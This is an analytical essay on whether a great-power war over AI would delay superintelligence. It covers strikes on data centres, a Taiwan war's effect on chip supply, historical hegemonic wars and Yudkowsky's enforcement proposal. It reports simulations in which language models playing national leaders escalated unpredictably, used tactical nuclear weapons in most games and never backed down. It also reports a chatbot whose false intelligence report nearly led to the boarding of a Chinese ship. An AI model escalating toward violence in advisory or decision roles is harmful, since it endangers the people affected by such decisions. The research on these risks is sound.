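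Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war at another 60%. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that deterrence or sabotage works roughly as the theory predicts. His figures also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. This would not necessarily lead to world war, since the attacks might be entirely digital and the Americans might carry on in better-protected buildings, but 17% is uncomfortably large compared with the 25% chance that the theory works.

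### American options against a Chinese lead

Most of this writing casts China as the challenger. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also considers what the United States might do if China were ahead. It divides the race into four periods: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. It recommends tracking frontier AI better, preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI, and holding a planning exercise on when and how the United States might block a Chinese AGI project.

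According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, the CNAS report's lead author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, discusses physical sabotage and cyberattacks, which he thinks might not bring large-scale retaliation. Bombs and missiles come last, as the option that "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". The report's summary recommends only running an exercise, although TechRadar's headline makes bombing sound like a proposal. CNAS also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail, so it rejects the premise that would make an attack most tempting.

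Chinese readers may not find this reassuring. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the discussion of strikes as "indistinguishable from terrorism" and as a sign of ideas that could later become American policy. The editorial is partly propaganda, but a government trying to decide whether a stronger America would leave it alone might well take notice when people close to Washington discuss bombing it.

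Attacks on data centres are also easier to imagine now than when Wildeford and Delaney called them beyond the pale. TechRadar reports that Iranian missiles hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military systems offline. These strikes do mean that armies now regard data centres as targets, but they are little evidence of whether China would strike first, because Iran was already at war and has no nuclear weapons.

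### War by accident

A war over AI could also begin without anyone deciding it was worthwhile. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they were ahead and expect to win a confrontation. One of them might already have been hacked without knowing it. Rendall and colleagues worry most about a crisis in which leaders have little time, face huge amounts of AI-generated information and increasingly trust AI.

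Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues are not sure all of them would keep that promise, because a weaker state that feared losing its weapons in a surprise attack might automate its response. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. They accept that AI could also make leaders better informed and less prone to panic, but a system that is usually right may be especially dangerous when it is wrong, since people will have stopped checking it.

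*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how five language models behaved in simulated crises among eight imaginary countries over two simulated weeks. The models chose each country's actions from 27 options, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

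In a more recent test, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave way, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive under a deadline, which is worrying if AI leaves leaders with less time to decide.

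These results are weak evidence about real wars. A model loses nothing when a simulated city is destroyed, it may respond as if the exercise were fiction, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested. No government appears to have given a chatbot control of nuclear weapons. The simulations are more relevant to the advice a frightened leader might get from a chatbot.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

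A chatbot's mistake has already brought American forces close to a confrontation with China, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to an intelligence report circulating in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

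Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives a fuller retelling of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command fed a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official report, which made them look like other intelligence that commanders were used to trusting. Officials did not examine the report closely until shortly before the operation, which they called off after finding the mistake.

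The outlets differ slightly on how many sources support each detail. Ynet attributes the whole account of the preparations to four sources. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* cites four sources for the preparations to intercept the ship, but only two for the detail that armed personnel were getting ready to board it while aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged 'nuclear' cargo* adds that neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original information came from, responded to CNN. All these outlets rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

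One of those sources said the false report "almost started a war". *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), in The Intercept, goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. The incident seems to have been a long way from that. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and China was furious, but there was no war. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if Chinese sailors had died, but both governments would have had several chances to stop escalating.

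The Yinhe case also shows that people can make this kind of error without AI. The chatbot sped up the process and made a bad guess look more convincing by the time it reached commanders. BOL News reports that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single system for independently checking their AI tools' output.

### Three possible wars

The effects of a war over AI depend heavily on the kind of war. In limited strikes on AI facilities, one great power physically attacks another's data centres, chip factories or their power supply, and both sides stop before the fighting spreads. Cyberattacks alone don't count, though they might come first. Delaney's 25% is the closest available estimate, but it covers threats and cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, and it assumes that the United States gets close to superintelligence. He thinks each more violent step is much less likely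 than the one before, so the probability of actual strikes should be well below 25%.

In later sections, "a war over Taiwan" means a war that begins with a Chinese invasion or blockade and draws American and Chinese forces into fighting each other, without a large nuclear exchange. Taiwan's chip factories give the two countries, which are competing over AI, another reason to care who controls the island. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Outside experts have been more pessimistic. In an Atlantic Council survey published in February 2025, 65% of the strategists who responded expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share of respondents who expected an attack, not the probability of one, and a great-power war is less likely than an attack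 because the United States might stay out.

In a general nuclear war, great powers fire large numbers of nuclear weapons at each other's territory. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than ten million people by 2045. In its 2024 report, the median expert gave this a 5% chance and the median superforecaster 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year. These figures include wars unrelated to AI, such as one between India and Pakistan, so the chance of a general nuclear war over AI should be lower, unless the AI race has become much more dangerous than the forecasters expected.

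These probabilities can't simply be added, because one war may turn into another. Delaney notes that if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish. A limited strike could also grow into a general war if the victim mistook it for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. That mistake is easier to make when AI companies and the military share power lines and networks.

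## How much would a war slow AI, and whom would it slow most?

A war over Taiwan could cut off most of the world's new AI chips, but AI companies would still have the chips already in their data centres and the knowledge of how to use them. How long the delay lasted would depend on how quickly factories elsewhere could replace Taiwan's, and on how much progress researchers could make with the hardware they had. (Whether a delay would be worth having is a separate matter.)

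### How an AI chip is made

An AI chip passes through several companies, most of which have few competitors. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how one is made. Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software, and TSMC typically makes the processor in a factory called a fab. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies stacks of very fast memory. A step called advanced packaging joins the memory to the processor, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai build the finished systems.

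The most advanced fabs also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the smallest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Akimitsu found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging for AI chips and that the three memory companies supply their entire market.

Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge fabrication at 92%, but that number comes from a 2021 source. The US International Trade Administration, quoted in The Hilltop (2026), still puts it above 90%. The share is smaller if "leading-edge" is defined more broadly. Chip generations are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer technology, and I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* gives Taiwan 68% of world capacity in 2023 for everything from 16 nanometres down. It reports a forecast that Taiwan's share will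 fall to 60% by 2027, with 17% in the United States.

TSMC's own factories in Arizona account for some of the shift. The first began volume production in late 2024 and now contributes to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The second should start in the third quarter of 2027, and the third is due to receive its equipment that September. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) describes plans for ten fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, where work on the fifth phase began on 4 December. Arizona is only a partial substitute for Taiwan until the packaging plants open. In April, *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, noted that even American-made chips had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

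### How long would it take to replace Taiwan?

Published estimates of the delay range from under two years to well over a decade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report estimating that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 ChinaTalk newsletter article predicting that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

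These estimates are partly about different things. Catching up with TSMC's technology could be fairly quick, since, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market before TSMC. But a company that can make one excellent chip may still be far from making millions of them cheaply. ChinaTalk assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including its engineers and the suppliers of materials that Intel and Samsung use. Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, interviewed for the article, thought new fabs would take at least a few years and would then struggle to produce enough working chips without Taiwanese staff.

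The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that a fab typically takes three to five years to build. TSMC's first Arizona fab took more than four years from announcement to volume production, even in peacetime and with help from experienced Taiwanese engineers. A war might remove planning delays, but every country would want new fabs at once, and all the fabs would need machines from ASML. Delivery times for chipmaking equipment are already growing from three months to six or even eight, according to the French site Comptoir Hardware (2026).

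If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, recovery seems more likely to take around five years than 20 months or 15 years, partly because there is much more capacity outside Taiwan than there was in 2022. This is a rough judgement, and *Taiwan war timelines* says that nobody has modelled the question properly. If the fabs survived a blockade with their staff and equipment intact, production might recover within months of the blockade ending.

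*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains why the industry would probably not respond by spreading production across many small factories, or fabs. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2015 TSMC was planning one for $26 billion. Such costs have driven most companies out. About 20 manufacturers could make 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make the later 22- and 20-nanometre generations. Manufacturers also improve and cut their costs with practice, which favours whoever already makes the most chips. Small fabs would therefore make expensive chips, so progress would slow even if the industry switched to them.

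Gwern points out that the steady growth in computing power since the 1950s is poor evidence that the chip industry would survive a major war, because no such war has struck the countries that make chips in that time. He makes this point in an essay about delaying computer simulations of human brains, in which he declined to argue that a slowdown would be desirable.

### A stock of chips and a flow of new ones

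AI depends on the total stock of chips, and a factory only adds to that stock, so the effect of losing a factory is easy to misjudge. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and would add 200 in the first year and 600 in the second, reaching 900. If a war cuts these additions by 90%, the world adds only 20 and then 60, and has 180 after two years. If additions then resume at 600 a year, making up the missing 720 units takes another 1.2 years.

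The delay is much longer if fabs are destroyed. Suppose additions stay at 60 a year for three more years while companies build replacements. The stock is then 360 after five years, and at 600 a year it takes another 0.9 years to reach 900.

| What happens | Stock after two years | Time to reach 900 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 900 | 2 years | none |
| Additions fall 90% for two years | 180 | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |
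| Fabs destroyed, low additions for five years | 180 | 5.9 years | 3.9 years |
| Half the original stock lost, additions normal | 850 | about 2.1 years | about a month |

The last row is closest to limited strikes on data centres. When the stock of chips is tripling every year, most of the chips that will exist in two years have not been made yet, so losing even half of today's makes little difference if companies can find buildings and electricity for the new ones. A general nuclear war could destroy factories, power grids and data centres together, and none of these recovery estimates would apply.

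The delays measure how much later the world would reach a fixed amount of compute. A world at peace would keep adding compute past 900. If its stock kept tripling, it would have 2,700 after three years, compared with 780 in the world where additions fell for two years. But growth could be slower than in the example. Comptoir Hardware reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that TSMC's packaging capacity will rise by 114% in 2027 but only 27% in 2028. The slower the growth, the less difference two lost years of additions would make.

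The example also assumes that chips last forever. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), AI chips typically last only a few years. If a quarter of the stock wore out or became useless each year, adding 60 units a year could sustain a stock of at most 240. Companies might keep old chips running longer in a shortage, but a long enough war would still erode the advantage of having bought many beforehand.

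### What a war would leave untouched, or speed up

A war would delay AI less than it delays compute, because researchers also find ways to do more with the same chips. The AI 2027 forecast attributes about half of past progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. In the example, the stock of compute grows 1.8-fold in two years of war, instead of the normal ninefold. Counted in doublings, that is about 27% of normal growth. If algorithms kept improving at their usual speed, AI would progress at about 63% of its usual speed and be roughly nine months behind after two years.

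Researchers need chips to test their ideas, though, so better algorithms would probably come more slowly too. If algorithms, which account for half of progress, improved at half speed, the delay would grow to about 15 months. But a chip shortage might push researchers towards more efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected, and nobody knows how large that effect would be.

Governments could make up for some of the lost chips by pooling those that remained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study estimating that a single AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. If the leading company has 40% of its own country's chips, and the stock in the example is that country's, the company would have 360 units after two years without a war and 72 with one. A wartime national project that took over every company's chips would have 180, half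 of what the leader would have had in peacetime. The project might do better still if the government shut down services for ordinary customers and used the chips running them for research. For whoever ran the project, a war could thus cause a fairly modest delay while removing every domestic competitor.

Military spending would help less than one might expect, because the chip industry is already very well funded. ServerNews (2026), a Russian trade site, reports that TSMC plans to invest $60–64 billion this year, more than the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project. Construction times and a shortage of skilled people hold back new fabs more than funding does, and money can't quickly fix either. But large military orders can make a technology cheaper and more reliable. Gwern's essay gives the example of a vacuum tube that the Second World War had made common, which engineers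 then used in one of the first modern computers.

Electricity and buildings are also in short supply. ServerNews reports that by June construction had begun on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026, and Akimitsu says connecting a new power plant to the American grid typically takes about five years. If work on data centres and power plants continued while chips were scarce, companies could install new chips as soon as fabs supplied them, and AI might catch up quickly.

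### Who would lose more?

If a war slowed every country equally, the leader would stay in the lead. A war would cause a strategic reset only if it slowed the leader more than its rivals, and it is hard to say whether a war over Taiwan would do that to the United States.

*Taiwan war timelines* leans slightly towards the United States keeping its advantage, although its author is very unsure. American companies start with more compute and would still have Intel and the Arizona fabs. China also relies on Taiwan for many of its chips, and the US government would almost certainly block sales of American chips to China and crack down on smuggling. Even if China captured Taiwan, it would have trouble getting TSMC's engineers to cooperate.

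China's own fabs, however, would probably survive a war that was not mainly about AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign fabs, including TSMC's, for advanced chips. If China had already made that change, it would lose little when Taiwan's production stopped. The American industry would lose a great deal, because Nvidia's newest AI system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan and, according to the article, American factories are unlikely to make a meaningful difference before the AI race reaches a decisive stage.

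China could also make it harder for the United States to rebuild. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu points out that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters, but having none could stop production. China would have shortages too, since it would probably lose access to whatever foreign memory and chipmaking equipment it still used.

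The United States has more chips than China, but in a long war the number each country could add every year would matter more, so the country that benefited from a short war might not benefit from a long one. Suppose the United States starts with 90 units of chips and adds 5 a year, while China starts with 10 and adds 15. China would catch up in eight years if chips lasted forever, but in slightly less than four if a quarter of each country's stock wore out every year. These figures are invented, and it is far from certain that China would produce more chips than the United States.

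A peace settlement could change the result again. If Taiwan's fabs survived, China might demand access to their chips or technology in return for ending a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests the American government might agree if it didn't see how much AI mattered.

### A simulation of an invasion

*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a 2025 LessWrong post, seems to be the only attempt to quantify the American lead after an invasion. It projects the monthly compute of the leading American and Chinese companies in AI 2027, starting in May 2025. The American company starts with about nine times as much compute, but the Chinese company's compute grows faster.

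An invasion then limits both countries to domestic chips, together about 10% or less of the former world supply. The post calculates that American companies would receive new chips 12 to 18 times more slowly. Each government pools its companies' compute, which gives its leading company 2.5 times what it had. The simulation estimates progress by adding up the square root of each month's compute, to give algorithms half the credit. A second version adds up compute directly, to represent a time when AI systems do most of the research.

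In the first version, the American lead shrinks to three months if the invasion comes in March 2026 and to eight months if it comes in November 2026. Both results assume that China steals an advanced American model in January 2027; without the theft, the United States keeps its lead. In the second version, the two countries draw level about three years after the starting date.

The simulation can't show that an invasion would erase the American lead, because it largely assumes this. The text says that an invasion would restrict both countries, but the code cuts only the American company's new chips, by a factor of 18, while the Chinese company's compute keeps growing fivefold every year. On these figures, China has more compute than the United States by July 2027, 16 months after an invasion in March 2026. If Chinese additions fell by the same factor, the American project would still have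 more than five times as much compute on that date. The actual result would probably fall between these two cases, since China has its own fabs.

Both invasion dates have also passed without an invasion. The post was about what would happen if one came, so this doesn't refute it, but its starting figures are now out of date and the Arizona fabs make more chips than they did then. It would be useful to repeat the exercise with current figures and a cut to Chinese supply.

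### What the Iran war did to chips and data centres

The war with Iran has disrupted chipmaking supplies and data centres since February 2026. Chipmakers use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks. Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium and shipped nearly all of it through the Strait of Hormuz. The strait's closure and Iranian strikes on Qatar's main gas plant cut off most of that supply. Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported helium and similar gases from Qatar in 2025, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

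In March, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the shortage would affect fabs within weeks. A sales executive at the Swiss company VAT, which makes components for the chip industry, told Reuters in *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) that it was already affecting production there. One American supplier told a customer to expect no more than half its usual helium.

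Chipmakers then found other suppliers. The Taiwanese news site UDN (2026) reports that the American share of Taiwan's helium purchases rose from under 4% in 2025 to nearly 60% in the first half of 2026. In November, a chemist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any company shutting a plant. TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41% higher than a year earlier, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that the company raised its full-year sales growth forecast to 44%. AI models kept improving too. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that China has narrowed the gap with the United States since May.

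The loss of helium was relatively easy to absorb. The chip industry uses only about a fifth of the world's supply, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (2026), summarising a CBS report. With 70% of the supply remaining, chipmakers could get what they needed by outbidding other buyers, and helium is a small part of a chip's cost. AI companies could not do the same if they lost Taiwan's fabs, because they would be short of the chips themselves and no other country makes enough to sell. The helium shortage also continues. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that short-term prices have tripled and that Qatar expects full repairs to take at least three years.

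The strikes on data centres also did little to slow AI. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites in March, but AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as local and limited. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August. Amazon later said that customers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had permanently lost data, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. CNN also found that insurance for data centres was becoming expensive or unobtainable, which could discourage companies from building in the region long after the fighting ends.

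Amazon had advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and most of its data centres were far from the war. The United States and China have most of the world's AI data centres, so in a war between them there might be much less spare capacity elsewhere.

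## What is the case that war would open the way to a better future?

The case for war as a strategic reset, in its strongest form, has five premises.

1. A great-power war would delay superintelligence by several years.
2. It would hurt the leader in AI more than its rivals, so the leader would lose its chance of a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The survivors, with their losses fresh in mind, would use the extra time to negotiate a new international order.
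4. That order would keep several independent powers alive, even after one or more of them built superintelligence.
5. Where several powers survive, people can compare ways of life and correct their mistakes, so values would improve and the future would end up better than the one an aligned singleton would have fixed.

The first four premises are empirical. The fifth is only partly empirical, because historians can study whether values change faster among rivals, but calling the changes improvements is a moral judgement. Even if all five were true, they would not by themselves justify starting a war.

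The argument depends on all five premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. A defender could answer that partial success is worth something, since an order that lasted only thirty years would still delay the singleton by thirty years. That delay helps if people use it to make a singleton less likely or its values better.

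### What Yudkowsky would risk for a delay

The best-known argument for risking nuclear war to delay AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has warned about superhuman AI for more than twenty years. In March 2023, an open letter called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, that he had not signed because he thought this was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted governments to track every GPU (the chips used to train AI) and to cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

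A forum post, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, reproduces what he wrote about enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement were building a GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban. He also wanted diplomats to state explicitly that preventing extinction from AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear states, he wrote, should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange", which he did not quantify, if needed to make large training runs less likely.

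Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop developing AI. His own article contains no such threat. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes on data centres, which governments should carry out even if a data centre's owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He also did not want a war to break one country's lead, and wrote that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Vice's headline is fairer than its article, since Yudkowsky does consider nuclear war the lesser disaster, but his reason is that he expects AI built under present conditions to kill everyone on Earth.

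This reason does not apply if the AI is aligned. One commenter on the forum post wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%, as the commenter did. To apply Yudkowsky's conclusion to an aligned singleton, a supporter of war would have to think that permanent rule by the wrong people was nearly as bad as extinction.

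He also wanted far more time than a war is likely to provide. AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. A war over Taiwan would provide a few years, according to the estimates.

Other commenters disagreed about whether bombing a data centre would start a war. One pointed out that Israel had destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian nuclear site in 2007, and that neither attack led to war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the cases are poor guides to what would follow a strike on China or the United States.

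Another forum exchange concerned *Formosa*, which estimated how much an invasion of Taiwan would add to the risk of catastrophe. One commenter objected that the estimate left out the most important effect, which was on the supply of chips. The commenter argued that if AI is the main source of existential risk in the coming decades, a large change in the number of chips could easily outweigh everything else in the forecast. A second commenter agreed, but could not tell whether the change would be good or bad. A third said that losing Taiwan's factories might give safety researchers a couple of extra years, but that China might have a larger share of the best chips once the industry recovered, which would make the race closer and more dangerous.

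For someone who fears an aligned singleton, the extra years for safety research matter little. The commenter counted the closer race as a harm, but under the second premise it is the expected benefit. Chip supply may therefore be the biggest factor in the estimate on either view, but whether the war looks better or worse depends on which AI disaster it is supposed to prevent.

### Wars that changed who was in charge

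Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, traces the third premise to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In this theory, one state at first stands clearly above the others. Economic or technological change then lets a rival grow faster, and the remaining states take sides. Eventually a small crisis sets off a war over who will lead, and the result establishes a new hierarchy. In Greece, naval power, trade and city walls had favoured Athens over Sparta, whose strength lay in farming and its army. The Spartans attacked once they believed that delay would help Athens.

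Gilpin counts three such wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation. The Thirty Years' War, which ended in 1648, is the best precedent for a strategic reset. It decided, among other things, whether the Habsburg dynasty would dominate Europe or independent states would share it. The Habsburgs failed, the peace treaty made national sovereignty the rule, and competition among the surviving states helped markets expand. This is close to what the reset argument predicts. But the war also brought death and destruction on a scale Western Europe had not seen since the Mongol invasions, and the states that came out of it went on to subdue much of the rest of the world.

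Gilpin would not generalise from this case. He wrote that his theory does not predict a war's consequences, that both main rivals may lose, and that the chief winner is often a rising power on the edge of the conflict. Athens and Sparta exhausted each other, and Macedonia then conquered the Greeks. A war between the two strongest powers thus helped a third to rule them both, contrary to the fourth premise. Gilpin added that the change need not be progress, since this war weakened and eventually helped to end one of history's great civilisations.

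The way scholars choose their examples is also a problem. *War and Systemic Capability Reconcentration* (1988) compares five definitions of these system-changing wars, because analysts do not fully agree on which wars qualify or why. If wars are listed because they changed the international order, we can't use the list to tell how often wars do so. American and Chinese armies have already fought each other once, in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Millions of people died, the front line ended up close to where the war had begun, and no new world order followed.

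Survivorship bias also makes the record look safer, because everyone who studies past wars lives in a civilisation that came through them. If each of Gilpin's three wars had carried a 63% chance of ending civilisation, it would still have survived all three about one time in twenty, so its survival rules out only very high risks. The true risk was surely much lower because no army in 1648, 1815 or 1918 had weapons that could destroy civilisation, but for the same reason those wars are a poor guide to one between nuclear powers.

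### Why 1945 went better than 1919

A war can destroy an old order without producing a good new one. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry concludes that the order the winners of a major war build depends on whether they can make commitments and restrain themselves. Talbert (2019), reviewing the book, calls this finding paradoxical because winners had the most success when they accepted binding institutions that limited what they could do. Weaker states have less reason to resist a leader whose promises they can believe.

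The two world wars are a natural test, because the survivors of both had strong reasons to want lasting peace. In 1919 the victors outlawed war except in self-defence and founded the League of Nations to punish aggressors, but twenty years later Europe was at war again. Gilpin blames a settlement that did not match the balance of power. The United States, which had helped to decide the war, never joined the League, and Germany was still potentially the strongest country on the continent. After 1945 the United States kept troops in Europe and Japan, paid for much of Western Europe's reconstruction and joined the institutions it had helped to found.

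Fresh memories of slaughter were therefore not enough to keep the peace. Ikenberry's theory suggests that American self-restraint did much to sustain the long peace, while Gilpin attributes it to nuclear deterrence between two superpowers. Both could be right, but it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed with only one such peace to study. The war's suffering is not the main cause in either explanation.

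The success of 1945 is also a problem for supporters of a reset, because the Western order depended on one country that was far richer and stronger than its allies, and a reset is supposed to leave nobody in that position. If a government can be trusted to restrain itself after winning a war, it might also restrain itself after winning the AI race, and an aligned singleton would then be much better than the argument for war assumes. Any reason to distrust the winner of the race also applies to the winner of the war.

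A defender can reply that war weakens its winners and makes them need allies, whereas the owner of a superintelligence would need nobody. The Second World War did leave Britain weaker and in need of allies, but the United States came out of it richer than it went in. The reply also holds only until the winner builds its own superintelligence.

In *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry (2019) lists four moments at which newly powerful states shaped a new order. The fourth is the end of the Cold War, which came about without a great-power war. The Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe and then broke apart.

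### Does defeat clear away entrenched interests?

The economist Mancur Olson had another explanation for renewal after war. As Econlib describes it, stable countries gain more lobbies as they age. For example, steel producers persuade the government to restrict imports, so everyone who uses steel pays more. Other industries see this and form their own lobbies. Each does a little harm, and together they slow economic growth. Olson predicted that countries where a dictatorship or foreign occupation had destroyed such groups would grow quickly "after a free and stable legal order is established". His examples were Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

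Applied to AI, the argument would be that a few companies, and the officials who depend on them, could become so entrenched that only a disaster would dislodge them. Olson's condition that a free legal order must follow is crucial, though. East Germany also lost its old interest groups under foreign occupation, but it got a new dictatorship and fell far behind West Germany.

His two examples also have other explanations. Germany and Japan had skilled workers and a lot of lost ground to make up, so they would probably have grown fast anyway. Some old institutions also survived the occupation. Much of Japan's civil service stayed in office, and some of the old business groups later regrouped in a looser form.

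The bigger difficulty is that occupation breaks up the losing side's interest groups, while weapons makers and security agencies in the winning countries usually come out of a war with more money and influence. An aligned singleton would most likely grow out of a winning country, where Olson's mechanism would not operate. Olson was also explaining economic growth, and a country can get rich quickly without becoming wiser about how to use its wealth.

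### Rivalry and better values

Kant's remarks about the dangers of a world state belong to a larger theory of progress through conflict. In his 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*, he starts from what he calls unsocial sociability. People want one another's company, but each also wants everything to go their own way, and the resistance they meet pushes them to develop their talents. He compares them to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because they compete for light, while trees standing alone grow crooked.

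States compete too, and Kant describes all wars as attempts to establish new relations among them, an aim he attributes to nature rather than to people. In his account, each war breaks up old political bodies and creates new ones, which also fail, until exhausted states join a league that protects them all. This may be the closest thing to the reset argument in classical philosophy. But states reach the league only after a long series of wars, and Kant says reason could have recommended it at the start, "with far less sad experience". He also thought constant preparation for war stunts human development, partly because rulers spend on weapons what they could have spent on education.

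Kant concedes to supporters of rivalry that in a secure union "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep". In his own time, rivalry prevented this because a state that neglected learning and culture, or restricted the freedom on which its trade depended, would lose influence to its neighbours, a pressure that also operates in peacetime.

Kant had become more critical of war by 1795, when he wrote *Perpetual Peace*. There he says that reason absolutely condemns war as a way of settling legal claims, because victory does not show who was right and a peace treaty ends one war while leaving states free to find a pretext for the next. Valdez (2017), in *It's Not about Race*, argues that Kant changed his mind about conflict after considering Europe's colonial wars. He still thought that rivalry could lead indirectly to progress if the rivals were fairly evenly matched, but colonial wars did not,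 because they spread back to Europe and encouraged cruelty in the people who fought them. If Valdez is right, a war between a state on the verge of superintelligence and a rival about to lose everything would be unlikely to lead to progress.

The best historical evidence that division can be good for people comes from *Escape from Rome* (2019), in which the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire contributed most to later progress by falling and never returning. Rome had ruled most of Europe's population, and no later conqueror held as large a share for long, whereas in China new dynasties repeatedly reunited the empire. Rulers in a divided Europe had to compete for money, skilled people and useful ideas, and Scheidel thinks this competition was essential to the later growth of modern science, industry and representative government.

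This supports the fifth premise more strongly than it supports war. The benefits took more than a thousand years to arrive, and many of the people who lived through Rome's collapse became poorer. Collapse also doesn't guarantee several lasting powers. China's dynasties fell too, often amid terrible violence, but someone usually reunited the country afterwards.

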